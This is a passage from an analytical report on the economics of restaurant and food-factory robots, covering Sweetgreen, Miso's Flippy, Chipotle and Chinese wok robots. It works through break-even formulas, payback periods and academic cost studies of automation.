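The label leaves open whether a shortage of money or the machine's economics mainly limits its spread. Restaurant Dive noted that Sweetgreen's losses leave it less room to pay for big changes across its restaurants. If a shortage of money is the whole explanation, the machine should spread quickly once a richer company owns it, and Wonder will be a fair test. But a machine that reliably saved $220,000 a year would be easy to finance, even for a chain that was losing money, because a lender or the maker could pay for it and take a share of the savings. Sweetgreen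 has not announced such a deal, which suggests the savings at its older restaurants are smaller or less certain.

The machine was also in too few restaurants to rescue the chain. If it saves 8% of sales in an eighth of the restaurants, it adds about one percentage point to the company's overall margin. Sweetgreen's restaurant-level margin fell from 20.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 10.4% two years later. Rising labour costs, weak sales and bigger portions of chicken and tofu reduced the margin by more than the machines could have added.

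Fast Casual reported that customers were moving towards wraps in the third quarter of 2026. A bowl machine could perhaps portion the filling, but someone still has to fold the wrap. If wraps keep gaining popularity, the machines will do a smaller share of the work even if none are removed.

### Whose account to trust

The people who know most about a robot usually have a financial interest in it. Neman told investors in November 2025 that Wonder's larger scale should lower the cost of each machine. Three months later, Sweetgreen's annual report said the company expected its costs for the technology, including equipment, maintenance and spare parts, to rise over time. Companies write risk warnings cautiously to protect themselves from lawsuits, and speak hopefully on calls to reassure shareholders. A later purchase price would settle the disagreement. Under the agreement, Sweetgreen pays Wonder's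 cost plus 5%. Neman put the 5% at about $25,000, which implies that each machine costs Wonder about $500,000.

Lore's account has a similar tension. He told Restaurant Business (*With Spyce acquisition, Wonder takes big step toward more automation*) that automating the kitchen was "not about saving labor", but said in the same interview that the machine would let Wonder make bowls with no labour and pass the savings on to customers. The first statement appeals to workers and the second to diners and investors. Wonder's staffing per order would show which is closer to the truth, but as a private company it does not have to publish that figure.

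An outside analyst's estimate can repeat the company's own figures. NACS, the convenience-store association, quoted an estimate by Sharon Zackfia of the investment bank William Blair that Sweetgreen's automated restaurants had a margin advantage of at least eight percentage points. She added seven points for labour to one for food, the same figures that Sweetgreen gives, so a forecaster can't treat her estimate as independent confirmation of the company's claim.

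Restaurant chains are usually the best sources on a machine because they pay for it, but the Infinite Kitchen's customers have a conflict of interest. It has had two users since Spyce's own restaurants, and both have owned its maker. Sweetgreen now holds about $86 million of Wonder's shares, so it still benefits when the machine looks good. Wonder wants to sell the machine to universities, hospitals and hotels, and Lore said it could build hundreds a year. An order from a buyer with no stake in either company would be stronger evidence than another statement from Sweetgreen or Wonder.

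Sweetgreen's quarterly filings show how many Spyce machines there are and how badly the company needed cash, and the supply agreement shows whether it meant to keep using them. Sales and repair costs for each restaurant would show whether the machines pay for themselves, but Sweetgreen does not publish those.

### Chowbotics, Cafe X, Karakuri and Kernel

Most robot companies leave much less paper behind, so their cases are harder to sort.

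Chowbotics, a Californian company, made Sally, a machine about the size of a large refrigerator that dispensed salads from canisters of ingredients. DoorDash, the delivery company, bought Chowbotics in February 2021 and closed it in the summer of 2022. Sally probably worked but promised too little profit to be worth DoorDash's attention. That explains the closure better than a change in priorities alone, because DoorDash was large enough to afford to continue and had seen the business from the inside for well over a year.

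Sweetgreen, like DoorDash, decided to stop owning a robot maker, but it found a buyer at a high price. The lack of a rescue for Chowbotics counts a little against the machine, but it is not conclusive, because investors were turning away from robot start-ups the year DoorDash closed the company. Weak demand may also have played a part, since the pandemic had emptied many of the hospitals, universities and offices that were Sally's natural customers.

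Cafe X served coffee from kiosks where a robot arm moved cups between automatic coffee machines and the customer. In January 2020 it closed its three sites in downtown San Francisco and kept those at the San Francisco and San Jose airports. The closures came before the pandemic, so it cannot explain them.

Cafe X used the same kind of machine to make the same drinks downtown and at airports, so a technical failure is unlikely to explain the downtown closures. Downtown customers could find a barista on almost any block, while airport travellers arrive at odd hours, are in a hurry and have few choices. The machine therefore probably worked but did not sell enough coffee downtown to cover its costs. A forecaster should record it as a partial deployment, limited to places where ordinary cafés are scarce or expensive to staff.

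Karakuri, a London company backed by the online grocer Ocado, built a machine that filled bowls to order. Its best-known trial was in the staff canteen at Ocado's head office, so its first customer was also an investor. The company later switched to a frying robot and closed in 2023, when money for such start-ups was scarce. Lack of money was the immediate cause, but a company that changes products before it runs out of money has usually had trouble selling the first one. British companies file their accounts and insolvency papers at Companies House, a public register, and those would be better evidence than the founders' farewell messages.

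Kernel is the clearest candidate for a pilot that ended because customers stayed away. Steve Ells, who founded Chipotle, opened the vegan restaurant in 2024 with a robot arm and a small staff. It later reopened as a sandwich shop with a larger staff, so it evidently had not run out of money. There is also little sign that a broken arm caused the change, since a company can repair an arm without changing its menu.

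But Ells changed the menu, the name and the staffing together, so we cannot tell from the outcome whether diners disliked the robots or wanted meat. Changing only the staffing would have been a cleaner test. Restaurants rarely run that test because an owner who is losing money wants to fix everything at once.

### Chipotle's two trials

In 2024, Chipotle began testing the Autocado, which prepares avocados for guacamole, and Hyphen's automated makeline at two California restaurants. Fortune (2024) reported that any expansion would depend on feedback. That is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but an outsider cannot tell what result would count as success or when the trial would end.

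The two machines could easily have different outcomes. The Autocado does a small, unpleasant job in the back of the kitchen, where it can stop for an hour without customers noticing. It would fail mainly by saving too little time. The makeline assembles customers' orders, so a fault at noon loses sales. But it could bring larger savings, because it fills the bowls and salads that make up most digital orders. Its consistent portions would also please customers who complain about getting less than others.

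Chipotle's venture capital fund has invested in both makers, so a favorable statement about the trials would be weak evidence, as it was with Karakuri and Ocado. Silence is also hard to interpret, as it was with Chippy, the tortilla-chip robot.

Neither trial can be assigned to one of the four causes until Chipotle says why it stopped or how many restaurants use the machine. Transcripts of its quarterly calls are the best place to look, because analysts ask about new equipment and executives have to answer on the spot. If an executive responds to a question about robots by talking about grills, the trial has probably not gone well.

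## Calculating whether a machine pays

A restaurant can lose money on a robot that works and makes food diners like. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that service robots are rare because of their economic value, not because they are technically impossible. Chains seldom publish the calculation, but outsiders can estimate it roughly from four numbers: the hours of work the machine removes each day, the hours it adds, the hourly cost of labour and the price of the machine. The fry station is a good place to practise because Miso has quoted prices for Flippy and baskets are easy to count.

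### How often the machine stops

Frying one basket takes several steps, from recognising the food to putting the empty basket back. If there are ten steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so about one basket in ten goes wrong. At 120 baskets an hour, the speed Miso quotes for the newest Flippy, that is a fault about every five minutes.

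In general:

Interventions per day = N × (1 − p^k)

Here N is the number of baskets a day, k is the number of steps per basket, and p is the chance that any one step succeeds.

The number of interventions depends on whether a maker's "99%" refers to a step or to a basket. At 500 baskets a day, 99% success per step means about 48 interventions a day, while 99% per basket means five. At 99.9% per basket, the restaurant has one intervention every two days, but that requires each of the ten steps to succeed 99.99% of the time.

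| Baskets that succeed | Interventions per day, at 500 baskets | Chance of a day with none |
|---|---|---|
| 90.4% | 48 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

Real faults are not independent. A bent basket or a greasy camera can spoil a whole run of baskets, so a restaurant would probably have more trouble-free days than the table suggests, and a few much worse days. Most faults will also come at mealtimes, when the machine cooks most of its baskets.

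### Why someone has to stand by

If a machine has five faults a day and each takes three minutes to clear, the work takes 15 minutes a day. Subtracting only those 15 minutes from the hours saved isn't enough, because nobody knows when the faults will come and food left in hot oil keeps cooking. Someone who knows how to clear the machine has to be within reach of the fryer for as long as the restaurant is open.

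That person can do other work, as long as they can drop it. With ten people on shift, somebody packing orders can usually step over to the fryer. With three, one may be at the drive-thru window, one at the grill and one assembling sandwiches, and the manager can't take the fry cook off the schedule without leaving another post empty several times a day. Standing by can therefore take anything from a few minutes of labor to a whole job.

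If the machine has one fault every two days, a manager might risk running a shift with one person fewer. Raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9% saves less than 15 minutes a day of clearing faults, but it may make that smaller shift possible.

Workers who know how to clear the machine also keep leaving. Jacob Brewer, then Miso's chief strategy officer, told HR Dive that the company had not planned for restaurants where the whole staff turns over within a year of being trained. Miso responded by making Flippy 2 simpler to learn. Rogelberg reports that the third generation cuts staff interactions by 90%. If all of those interactions were faults, five faults a day would become one every two days. Many were probably loading and other routine work, though, so a buyer should ask for the fault rate per 1,000 baskets.

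Refilling and cleaning are easier to schedule, but they still take time. If a worker spends a minute refilling the bins for every ten baskets, 500 baskets a day require 50 minutes of refilling. Wiping grease off the arm, the rail and the bins might take another 30 minutes, and clearing faults 15, for a total of 95 minutes of work a day. These times are guesses, and measuring the real ones is one of the best uses of a pilot.

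Robots can also break down without warning (Fortune, 2022). According to its 2026 offering circular, Miso Robotics pays for repairs to machines under warranty and for regular covered maintenance, so the restaurant's main cost is paying someone to fry by hand until the technician arrives. For a station that runs 12 hours a day, one day of hand frying a month would cost about $3,300 a year in labour at $23 an hour, assuming the manager can find someone at short notice. In Foodservice Equipment Reports' *How To Spec Kitchen Robots*, one manufacturer advises buyers to ask whether a supplier has an established service network and how easy it is to reach.

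### Break-even hours

For a rented machine, the basic formula is:

Break-even hours per day = F ÷ (365 × w)

F is the yearly fee, and w is the full cost of an hour's work, including payroll taxes and insurance. Flippy's fee of about $5,000 a month is about $60,000 a year. At $23 an hour, roughly California's $20 fast-food minimum wage plus 15% for those added costs, the restaurant breaks even when the machine saves 7.1 hours of work a day. At $13.80, a $12 wage plus 15%, the machine has to save 11.9 hours a day.

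HR Dive did a similar calculation in 2022, when Miso charged $5,000 for installation and $3,000 a month. Brewer compared that price with the wages of someone handling baskets for four hours around each meal. In a restaurant serving three meals a day, that is 12 hours, or $65,700 a year at $15 an hour. The robot cost $41,000 in its first year and $36,000 a year after that. HR Dive then used the average wage of a fast-food cook at the time, $11.63. The robot still cost less in the three-meal restaurant, where wages came to about $51,000 a year. A restaurant serving two meals would have paid the cook about $34,000, less than the robot cost in any year.

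The fee has risen since then. *Want Fries with Your Machine Learning?*, in the Los Angeles Times, gave the rent of the new model as $5,400 a month with nothing to pay up front. The increase from $3,000 to $5,000 is two-thirds, the same proportion as a rise in labour cost from $13.80 to $23 an hour. A restaurant whose labour cost rose that much over the same years would still need to save 7.1 hours a day. Where wages rose less, renting a Flippy has become harder to justify. This comparison is a little unfair to Miso, since the new machine is faster and the installation fee has gone, but it weakens the argument that rising wages are steadily making the robot a bargain.

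At the present fee, HR Dive's three-meal restaurant breaks even when labour costs $13.70 an hour, and its two-meal restaurant when labour costs $20.55 an hour. Both figures assume the robot removes every hour of the job.

### When the machine saves only part of the job

A fuller formula subtracts the work that the machine creates and adds any other gains:

Yearly gain = 365 × w × (h − m) + V − F

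Here h is the hours the machine removes each day, m is the hours it adds, and V is the yearly value of everything else, such as less waste. With the 95 minutes of added work, the break-even point rises to 8.7 hours at $23 an hour and 13.5 hours at $13.80.

HR Dive reported from a White Castle in Mokena, Illinois, where the fry station had traditionally taken two people. With Flippy 2, one still loaded the frozen food while the other helped at the drive-thru, so h, the hours the robot took over, was about half the station's total.

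Whether saving half the labor covers the fee depends on how many people worked the station. Two people working 12 hours a day put in 24 hours of labor, so the machine would save 12. At $13.80 an hour, those 12 hours cover the fee with about $400 a year to spare. At a station with one person, the machine would save only six hours, and the restaurant would lose roughly $10,000 a year at $23 an hour or $30,000 at $13.80. To break even, it would have to run the station more than 14 hours a day at the higher wage and almost around the clock at the lower one.

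Miso now claims labour savings of much more than half. Miso Robotics' press release *High Turnover and Dangerous* (2025) gives an 89% reduction in fry-station labour costs, and Rich Hull told QSR Web that the machine can handle 90% of the labour. An 89% reduction would save 10.7 hours at a station staffed by one person for 12 hours. Those savings would easily cover the fee if labour costs $23 an hour, but not if it costs $13.80.

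Someone is posted at the fryer for 12 hours, but much of that time may be spent waiting for orders. Miso says 120 baskets an hour is twice a person's speed, so a person would cook 60. Flippy machines in service have averaged something like 250 baskets a day, which would take a person only 4.2 hours at that speed. (Miso's claims for Flippy 2 in Fox Business' *'Flippy' the robotic fry cook gets an upgrade* imply a human speed nearer 46, and so about 5.4 hours.) At 60 baskets an hour, 7.1 hours of work requires about 430 baskets a day, and the low-wage restaurant needs about 715.

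In a large, busy kitchen where the fry cook never leaves the station, a machine also saves the waiting time that managers pay for. In a small kitchen, whoever does the frying also does other work, so the hours saved are closer to four than to 12.

### Speed, oil and waste

Labour savings alone don't cover the fee in many restaurants, so the vendor's other claims matter. Miso Robotics' *Meet Flippy Fry Station*, a product page, lists staff retention, food waste and faster service alongside labour. The amounts Miso has put on the total vary:

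- In the Los Angeles Times article, its head of sales said that the machine could bring $5,000 to $20,000 a month in lower costs and extra revenue.
- In the November 2025 press release, Miso claimed over $75,000 a year in new profit per restaurant, including more than $5,000 a month from faster service and less waste.
- In the 2026 circular, written for investors, it said that it "believes" a Flippy "could" improve gross margin by over $100,000 a year, depending on sales.

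The other figures in the press release roughly reproduce the $75,000. Miso puts the yearly cost of a fry station at $86,000, and 89% of that is about $76,500. Adding $60,000 for speed and waste and subtracting a $60,000 fee leaves about $76,500. If Miso calculated it this way, labour contributes only $16,500 after the fee, and nearly four-fifths of the profit comes from speed and waste.

Miso may be counting wasted food twice, because it attributes the $86,000 partly to staff turnover, burns and wasted food, and also includes wasted food in the $5,000 a month.

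It's also easy to double-count the benefit of a worker whom the robot frees. The restaurant can cut the worker's hours and save the wages, or move the worker and sell more, but it can't do both with the same person. Miso advertises "repurposing" staff on its product page, and White Castle chose to move them. Brewer said that orders there came out 15% to 25% faster, but also that waiting for fries might delay a 90-second order by about three seconds, which is only 3%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the extra person at the drive-thru. White Castle could have added that person without a robot by hiring someone for 12 hours a day, which at $13.80 an hour costs $60,400 a year, almost exactly Flippy's fee.

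Faster service earns money only when customers would otherwise have driven off. A restaurant that keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after paying for food and packaging needs $120,000 in new sales to make $60,000. If it sells $2 million a year, faster service alone would have to raise sales by 6%.

The savings on food and oil are more believable, though smaller. Sweetgreen claims its bowl machine saves food worth nearly 1% of sales. If a frying robot could match that, the same restaurant would gain about $20,000 a year. Removing twelve hours of work a day, or about two full-time jobs, would save around $6,000 more a year by reducing turnover, at the industry's turnover rate and replacement cost. Fewer burns are also a benefit, one some owners would pay for even if it never showed up in the accounts.

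Miso says in its press release that an independent third party confirmed its figures, but does not name the evaluator. Miso Robotics (2025) has published a study comparing restaurants with and without Flippy, and its files carry the name "Eco Labs" and a date in June 2025. If that is the study, and the name refers to Ecolab, the evaluator was one of Miso's investors. The evaluator may instead have been the consultancy WD Partners, whose Rob Seely said in the Los Angeles Times article that it had spent months quantifying the machine's benefits. Whoever the evaluator was, restaurants with and without the robot may differ in other ways, so a chain should prefer its own before-and-after figures.

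The table shows how each assumption changes the result for a one-person station that runs 12 hours a day, after a $60,000 fee. Figures are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Assumption | Yearly result at $23 an hour | Yearly result at $13.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot removes all 12 hours | +$41,000 | About zero |
| All 12 hours, less 95 minutes of added work | +$27,000 | −$8,000 |
| Robot removes half the hours | −$10,000 | −$30,000 |
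| Robot saves only the 4.2 hours of work in 250 baskets | −$25,000 | −$39,000 |
| Half the hours, plus $20,000 in food savings | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Half the hours, plus the $60,000 Miso claims for speed and waste | +$50,000 | +$30,000 |

In the last row, the machine is a good buy at any wage because the claimed $60,000 covers the fee even without any labour savings. If most restaurants could expect that, White Castle would have little reason to wait, yet it had at most 13 of the machines at the end of 2025. That fits the middle rows better, where the robot is profitable in some restaurants and loses money in others.

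### Payback period

If a restaurant buys a machine, or pays to install one, it also wants to know how soon it gets the money back:

Payback period in years = I ÷ (365 × w × (h − m) + V − R)

I is the upfront cost, and R is the yearly running cost, including any fee. The result depends heavily on the wage. At HR Dive's 2022 prices, a robot that saves 12 hours of work a day recovers its $5,000 installation fee in two months if the wage is $15 an hour, and in four months if it is $11.63. If the robot saves only eight hours a day at $11.63, it never recovers the fee, because it costs more each month than it saves.

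One maker told Foodservice Equipment Reports that customers get their money back in six to nine months, which requires a yearly gain of 1.3 to 2 times the purchase price. A $50,000 machine would have to clear $67,000 to $100,000 a year, equal to about 8 to 12 hours of work every day at $23 an hour. This is possible in a busy kitchen, but a buyer should ask which customers the maker is averaging. The Infinite Kitchen costs up to $500,000. At that price, it would take more than two years to pay for itself, before upkeep, even with the $220,000 yearly gain implied by Sweetgreen's claims.

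The payback period should also be shorter than the time the maker is likely to survive. When Picnic closed, Moto Pizza was left with $250,000 of idle machines. Renting avoids most of that risk, but the restaurant then depends on the fee not rising. Miso spent about $100,000 per machine in service in 2025, and a fee that covered this would raise the break-even point to 11.9 hours a day even in California.

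### The MIT cost study

Economists have done this kind of calculation for a whole economy. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examines which tasks that people do by eye would be cheaper to do with computer vision, software that interprets images. Earlier research had mostly examined whether AI might be able to do a task at all.

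The researchers found 414 such tasks in the O*NET catalogue for American businesses outside farming. They surveyed people who knew the tasks about how accurate a replacement would have to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost to build and run for five years. They assumed $1.77 million for initial engineering and about $243,000 a year for maintenance, plus data and computing. For each size of firm, they compared the total with what the firm paid people to do the task.

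*Beyond AI Exposure* concluded that only 23% of the pay going to tasks computer vision could do was worth automating. In its example, a bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system costs. On engineering costs alone, a company would need around 40 such bakeries to break even. The paper's term for this break-even point is "minimum viable scale."

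The result held up fairly well under different assumptions. Lowering any single cost raised the share of pay worth automating to 33% at most, and assuming that a system was worth twice as much as the worker raised it to 30%. With free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, it reached 49%. Sharing systems between firms made more difference. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, up to 88% of the pay would be worth automating if suppliers sold each system across a whole industry at competitive prices.

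Robot makers also sell one design to many restaurants, but scale lowers only the costs that customers share. Once the software exists, another bakery can use it at little cost, whereas every new Flippy needs an arm, a rail, installation and repairs. If the machine costs more at each site than it saves there, adding sites increases the loss.

Rogelberg says the study found that people are cheaper than AI more than 75% of the time. That is too broad, since the figure covers only visual tasks and measures a share of pay. It is also out of date, because the computing prices are from 2023, the engineering costs come from a single earlier project, and AI has since become much cheaper, though hardware costs have fallen more slowly. The researchers assumed that the system would match the worker's accuracy and that the firm would otherwise operate as before. They noted that people can switch to other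 tasks when work is slow, an advantage a fry cook has over Flippy.

Some of the same researchers have since asked how much of a task to automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work and ran experiments on how accuracy improves with more data and computing. Simplified, their formula for the cost of a task is:

Cost = [d × (1 − r) + (1 − d)] × labour cost + cost of the AI

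Here d is the share of the task that the AI could do, and r is the share of that work it actually takes over, which rises with accuracy. They found that good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so firms often do best by stopping short of near-perfect accuracy and keeping people for the rest of the work. For a single firm, about 11% of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating, mostly in part. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't mean that automation became less attractive after 2024.

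If a fry-station robot can do half the work, d is 0.5, and the restaurant still has to pay for the other half, however accurate the robot is. The formula is less useful in how it treats labour, because it assumes a firm can cut labour by any fraction, which a small restaurant can't do. The researchers also treat accuracy as the main limit on modern AI, and say physical ability matters more in robotics. Their results therefore probably make partial automation look easier than it is in a kitchen.

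### Redesigning the restaurant around the machine

All of these calculations are for a robot in a kitchen built for people. Ajay Agrawal, the Toronto economist, thinks putting robots in such kitchens is the mistake. He told Rogelberg that the restaurants that win will build around what robots do well "and then have people do other stuff".

The argument has historical support. Svanberg and colleagues point to electricity, where the larger adjustments came over the longer term, and say they didn't try to model such changes. Li and colleagues cite research on other technologies in which productivity improved only after firms had spent heavily on reorganising.

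A redesign can raise h by combining leftover pieces of several jobs into one. If the bins sit beside the freezer and the fried food comes out beside the packing counter, the person who packs orders might also feed the machine, and nobody has to stand at the fryer. The new layout can also reduce m by putting the machine where somebody is always within reach.

Suppose a redesign costs $150,000 and raises the hours saved at a one-person station from six a day to the full 12. At $23 an hour, the restaurant then gains about $41,000 a year after the fee and recovers the $150,000 in a little under four years. At $13.80, it gains about $400 a year and never recovers it. So redesign, as Agrawal suggests, can turn a loss into a profit where labour is expensive, but where labour is cheap it doesn't pay for itself unless it also brings in sales or removes other jobs.

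The number of people on shift matters as much as the wage. A quiet restaurant needs about three people to stay open whatever equipment it has, so a better layout can't save many hours there. A restaurant with 12 people on shift has far more spare minutes to combine.

Creator, Zume, Pazzi and Kernel all planned the business around the machine, and none of them lasted in that form, so a redesign is clearly not enough on its own. These companies are weak evidence about whether a machine pays, however, because each had only one or two kitchens to cover the whole cost of development, and some had too few customers. Sweetgreen is a better test because it already had a working chain. It reports large labour savings, as Agrawal would predict, but it has left the machine out of about half of its new restaurants.

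A fair test would also compare the redesigned kitchen with an equally well-designed one that has no robot. Some of the gain from a new layout would come without the robot, as White Castle's extra worker at the drive-thru suggests, so omitting this comparison would overstate the robot's contribution.

White Castle may soon provide some evidence. According to Miso Robotics, the chain has put Flippy at the fry station in its "Castle of Tomorrow", a showcase restaurant in Columbus, Ohio. If White Castle uses the same layout in its ordinary new restaurants and keeps the robot, the robot probably pays for itself. If it copies the layout without the robot, most of the benefit came from the building.

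## Comparing with the food machines that did spread

A list of failures can't show what caused them, so a forecaster has to check whether the machines that did spread had the same supposed faults. Almost every failed kitchen robot needed someone nearby to load and clear it. An ordinary grill also needs someone nearby, and every burger chain uses grills, so that need alone doesn't explain why the robots failed.

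The machines that did spread are used in food factories, the kitchens of the burrito chain Chipotle, dining rooms, and Chinese restaurants and canteens. Five conditions might explain their success: the volume of work at each site, how much of the task the machine covers, changes to the layout, price, and who does the repairs.

### Meal trays in food factories

Chef Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents out robot arms that put food into trays on factory lines for products such as frozen dinners. Software finds the tray and the right compartment, the arm scoops a portion or picks up a single item, and another program checks where the food landed.

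Chef trains this software mainly on records from its customers' production lines. Simulations and internet data worked poorly for food because even diced chicken varies daily in size, texture and moisture, according to Chef Robotics' *100 Million Servings and Counting* (2026). The company reports in *The Data Flywheel* (2026) that the robots also record failed picks, including the gripper's depth, angle and twist, so that the software can avoid similar ones. For a new ingredient, a program predicts the settings from ingredients the robots have already handled. Chef argues that rivals can't catch up quickly because a robot has to be good enough for a factory before it can collect such data.

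Chef's first customer was the frozen-food maker Amy's Kitchen, in 2022. The robots passed one million servings in 2023, 50 million in May 2025, 100 million in April 2026 and 120 million in July 2026. They now work in nearly 20 facilities in the United States, Canada and Europe. This growth is consistent with Chef's argument about data, but signing more customers would produce the same growth.

Chef's latest 20 million servings took about 100 days, or 200,000 a day, which is roughly 10,000 a day per facility. The unit is a little unclear because Chef describes the same total as both "servings" and "meals", and a tray with three ingredients might count once or three times. Its posts also give the number of servings and facilities but not the number of arms.

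PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports that Café Spice, a Chef customer, doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut excess food in its trays by 67%. Amy's Kitchen reported a 17% gain in labour productivity. Chef advertises a 60% gain, but Amy's has used the robots longest, so its figure is a better guide. According to a profile on YesPress, factories pay by the shift or by the meal, and Chef installs, maintains and updates the machines.

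Chef chose factories over restaurants. By its account, a restaurant that sells bowls or burritos assembles meals for about four hours a day, and one worker handles every ingredient. A factory line runs for 16 hours, and each worker adds only one to four ingredients. A robot arm that can handle two ingredients might therefore do a factory worker's whole job for 16 hours a day, but only a small part of a restaurant worker's job for four.

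Chef Robotics has also trained a two-armed system to assemble a burger in under a minute. The company reports that the system's success rate rose from 75% to 91.3% after one round of extra training. At 500 burgers a day, the system would still spoil about 43, and Chef says only 99% reliability is useful in production.

### Chipotle's grills, rice cookers and slicers

While Chipotle was testing robots, much plainer equipment was spreading through the chain. Its high-efficiency equipment package has a grill that cooks both sides of the meat at once, a three-pan rice cooker and a high-capacity fryer. The grill cooks chicken and beef in about half the usual time, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Chipotle Ups Its Dual-Sided Plancha Count, Tests Slicer*.

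The rice cooker solves a small, irritating problem. Staff used to cook rice in a big pot, move it to the makeline, wash the pot and start again, so a restaurant could run out of brown rice while the pot was being used for white. Restaurant Business (2025) reports that the new cooker cooks both at once and makes it easier to move the rice to the makeline. Chipotle trains staff on all three machines together.

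The grill went from about 10 restaurants to 74 in 2024. Cansler (2026) reports in *From AI to catering* that the whole package was in more than 1,700 restaurants by October 2026, and that Chipotle expected about 2,000 by the end of the year. The October figure is past the threshold of 1,000 restaurants, about two years after the grill reached 74.

New restaurants cannot explain most of that growth. According to Hospitality Technology (2025), Chipotle planned 315 to 345 openings in 2025. At that pace, openings since the start of that year would account for fewer than 700 of the 1,700, so the chain must have refitted about 1,000 existing kitchens. A vegetable slicer spread even faster, reaching every Chipotle restaurant by mid-2025 after about a year of testing.

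None of these machines replaces a whole job. People still load the grill, cut up the meat and fill the burritos, but they spend less time on each task and deal with fewer shortages at lunch. Chipotle pays for the equipment itself and kept buying after the first thousand, which suggests that the package is worth its cost. The company's accounts don't prove this. Its restaurant-level margin fell by 1.2 points to 23.3% in the third quarter of 2026, though other costs may have hidden a gain.

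### Robots that carry plates

Serving robots are wheeled cabinets with trays that carry food from the kitchen to the table. Fortune (2023) reported that the Chinese maker Pudu had deployed more than 56,000 worldwide and that the Californian maker Bear Robotics expected to have 10,000 in service by the end of that year. Another Chinese company, Keenon, has shipped more than 100,000 service robots to over 60 countries, according to Yanko Design's *KEENON Humanoid Pours Drinks at GCS 2026, 100,000 Others Run Hotels* (2026).

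These totals are much larger than any for cooking robots, but they are not counts of robots in restaurants. Keenon's includes hotel robots, and Bear's was a forecast. Shipping totals also include any robots that customers have returned.

Even if half the robots now sit in storerooms, the fleet is large for a machine that does so little. It can't take orders, and steps or an outdoor patio can stop it. Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, told Fortune that restaurants are "pretty chaotic places" where it is hard to introduce productive automation.

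Serving robots may have spread anyway partly because their faults are easy to work around. If one gets stuck in an aisle, a waiter can carry the plates the rest of the way. A stalled frying robot is a much more urgent problem. Serving robots also need little building work to install. Bear Robotics (2026) markets its newest and smallest model as fitting into a restaurant without any change to the floor plan.

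### Wok robots in China

A wok robot is a heated pan that rotates or has a mechanical stirring arm. A worker chooses a recipe on a screen, and the machine controls the heat, stirs the food and adds oil and seasoning. In many kitchens, staff pour in pre-cut, pre-portioned ingredients and plate the finished dish. The machine cooks a dish in under two minutes and cleans itself, according to KrASIA's *China's restaurant chains turn to robots after backlash against pre-made dishes*.

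Estimates of how far these machines have spread vary widely. In the Japanese edition of People's Daily, *中国の炒め調理ロボット市場、2030年に117億元突破へ メーカーの販売台数は200％超増* (2026) gives a trade association's figure of 30% for Chinese fast-food and casual dining chains. China Daily's *Robot chefs bring intuition to the mix* (2026) puts automated cooking at less than 2% of the country's catering industry. Both figures can be right, because most Chinese restaurants don't belong to such chains. The 30% may also include chains that have machines in only some of their restaurants.

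Counts for single chains are more reliable. The Star's *Robot chefs cut costs, boost efficiency in China* (2025) reports that the Changsha chain Bawan had put robots of its own design in all of its more than 500 restaurants by August 2025. The chain Laoxiangji had automated equipment in 451 restaurants that month, though Ma and Lu (2026), in *Robots enter China's kitchens, stirring a quiet revolution*, count steam cabinets and soup stations as automated equipment.

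Two machines at a fast-food restaurant in Shenzhen cook 600 to 700 dishes a day, People's Daily reports. In a school canteen in Guangzhou, one worker runs three machines and makes lunch for nearly 1,000 people. The founder of the robot maker T-chef told Ma and Lu that a factory canteen serving 2,000 employees cut its kitchen staff from more than 60 to about 20 after installing ten robots. This is a seller's account of one customer, and some of the cut may have come from reorganising the kitchen.

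The machines are cheap, at 30,000 to 100,000 yuan each (about $4,400 to $14,800). KrASIA describes a medium-sized one that costs about 60,000 yuan, lasts eight to ten years and costs 600 yuan a month to run. Over eight years, that is about 14,700 yuan a year, or one to two months of a Chinese chef's pay. Flippy's fee of about $60,000 a year is roughly two years of an American fast-food cook's pay. The gap is very large even if the Chinese estimates leave out most of the repairs.

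Wok robots also benefited from a backlash in China against pre-made dishes that restaurants reheat. Chains wanted to advertise fresh cooking without hiring more chefs, and diners often compared the robot's cooking with a reheated meal. American diners compare a robot's fries with fries cooked by a person, which are just as fresh.

The machines suit some menus much better than others. A market-research report cited in The Star's *China AI robot restaurant analyses diners’ faces, tongues to recommend health-focused dishes* (2026) found that restaurants use them mostly for fast food, group meals and the spicy cooking of Hunan and Sichuan, and rarely for seafood or Japanese food. Yang Jiancheng, who runs a robot maker in Beijing, told China Daily that his newest model is over 99% accurate on dishes it has trained on, but that its accuracy can fall to about 77% with unfamiliar ingredients.

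### The Beijing noodle shop

In August 2026 a robot noodle restaurant called Yujian Weilai began a trial in Beijing's Fengtai district. Its machines mix flour and water, press and cut the dough, boil the noodles and add broth, sauce and toppings. Robotic arms then put the bowl on a delivery robot, which takes it to the table a little over three minutes after the order.

According to Tao (2026), in *Robot-run noodle shop begins trial in Beijing*, the company said people still load the raw materials, clear tables and return the dishes, and portion drinks. It plans to automate the clearing and the drinks later. One or two staff work in the back during service. The Straits Times' *Beijing's robot noodle restaurant begins trial* (2026) adds that staff monitor the equipment. The kitchen also makes fresh sauces and toppings every day, so a person presumably still braises the beef.

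On its first day, 14 August, the shop served more than 130 people, all employees of Beijing Yuli Technology, which built the machines and runs the restaurant. This was a demonstration, since Yuli was serving its own staff in its own building. The company expected to open the shop to the public by the end of the month, which would better test whether diners like the noodles.

A bowl costs 16 to 19 yuan, no more than at an ordinary neighbourhood noodle shop. A forecaster can infer little about costs from this price, because Yuli earns its money from developing and testing products and can treat the restaurant as advertising. The menu has three noodle dishes. Yuli started work on the noodle machine around 2017 and is on its fifth generation, which is another reason to distrust the rule that the third generation succeeds.

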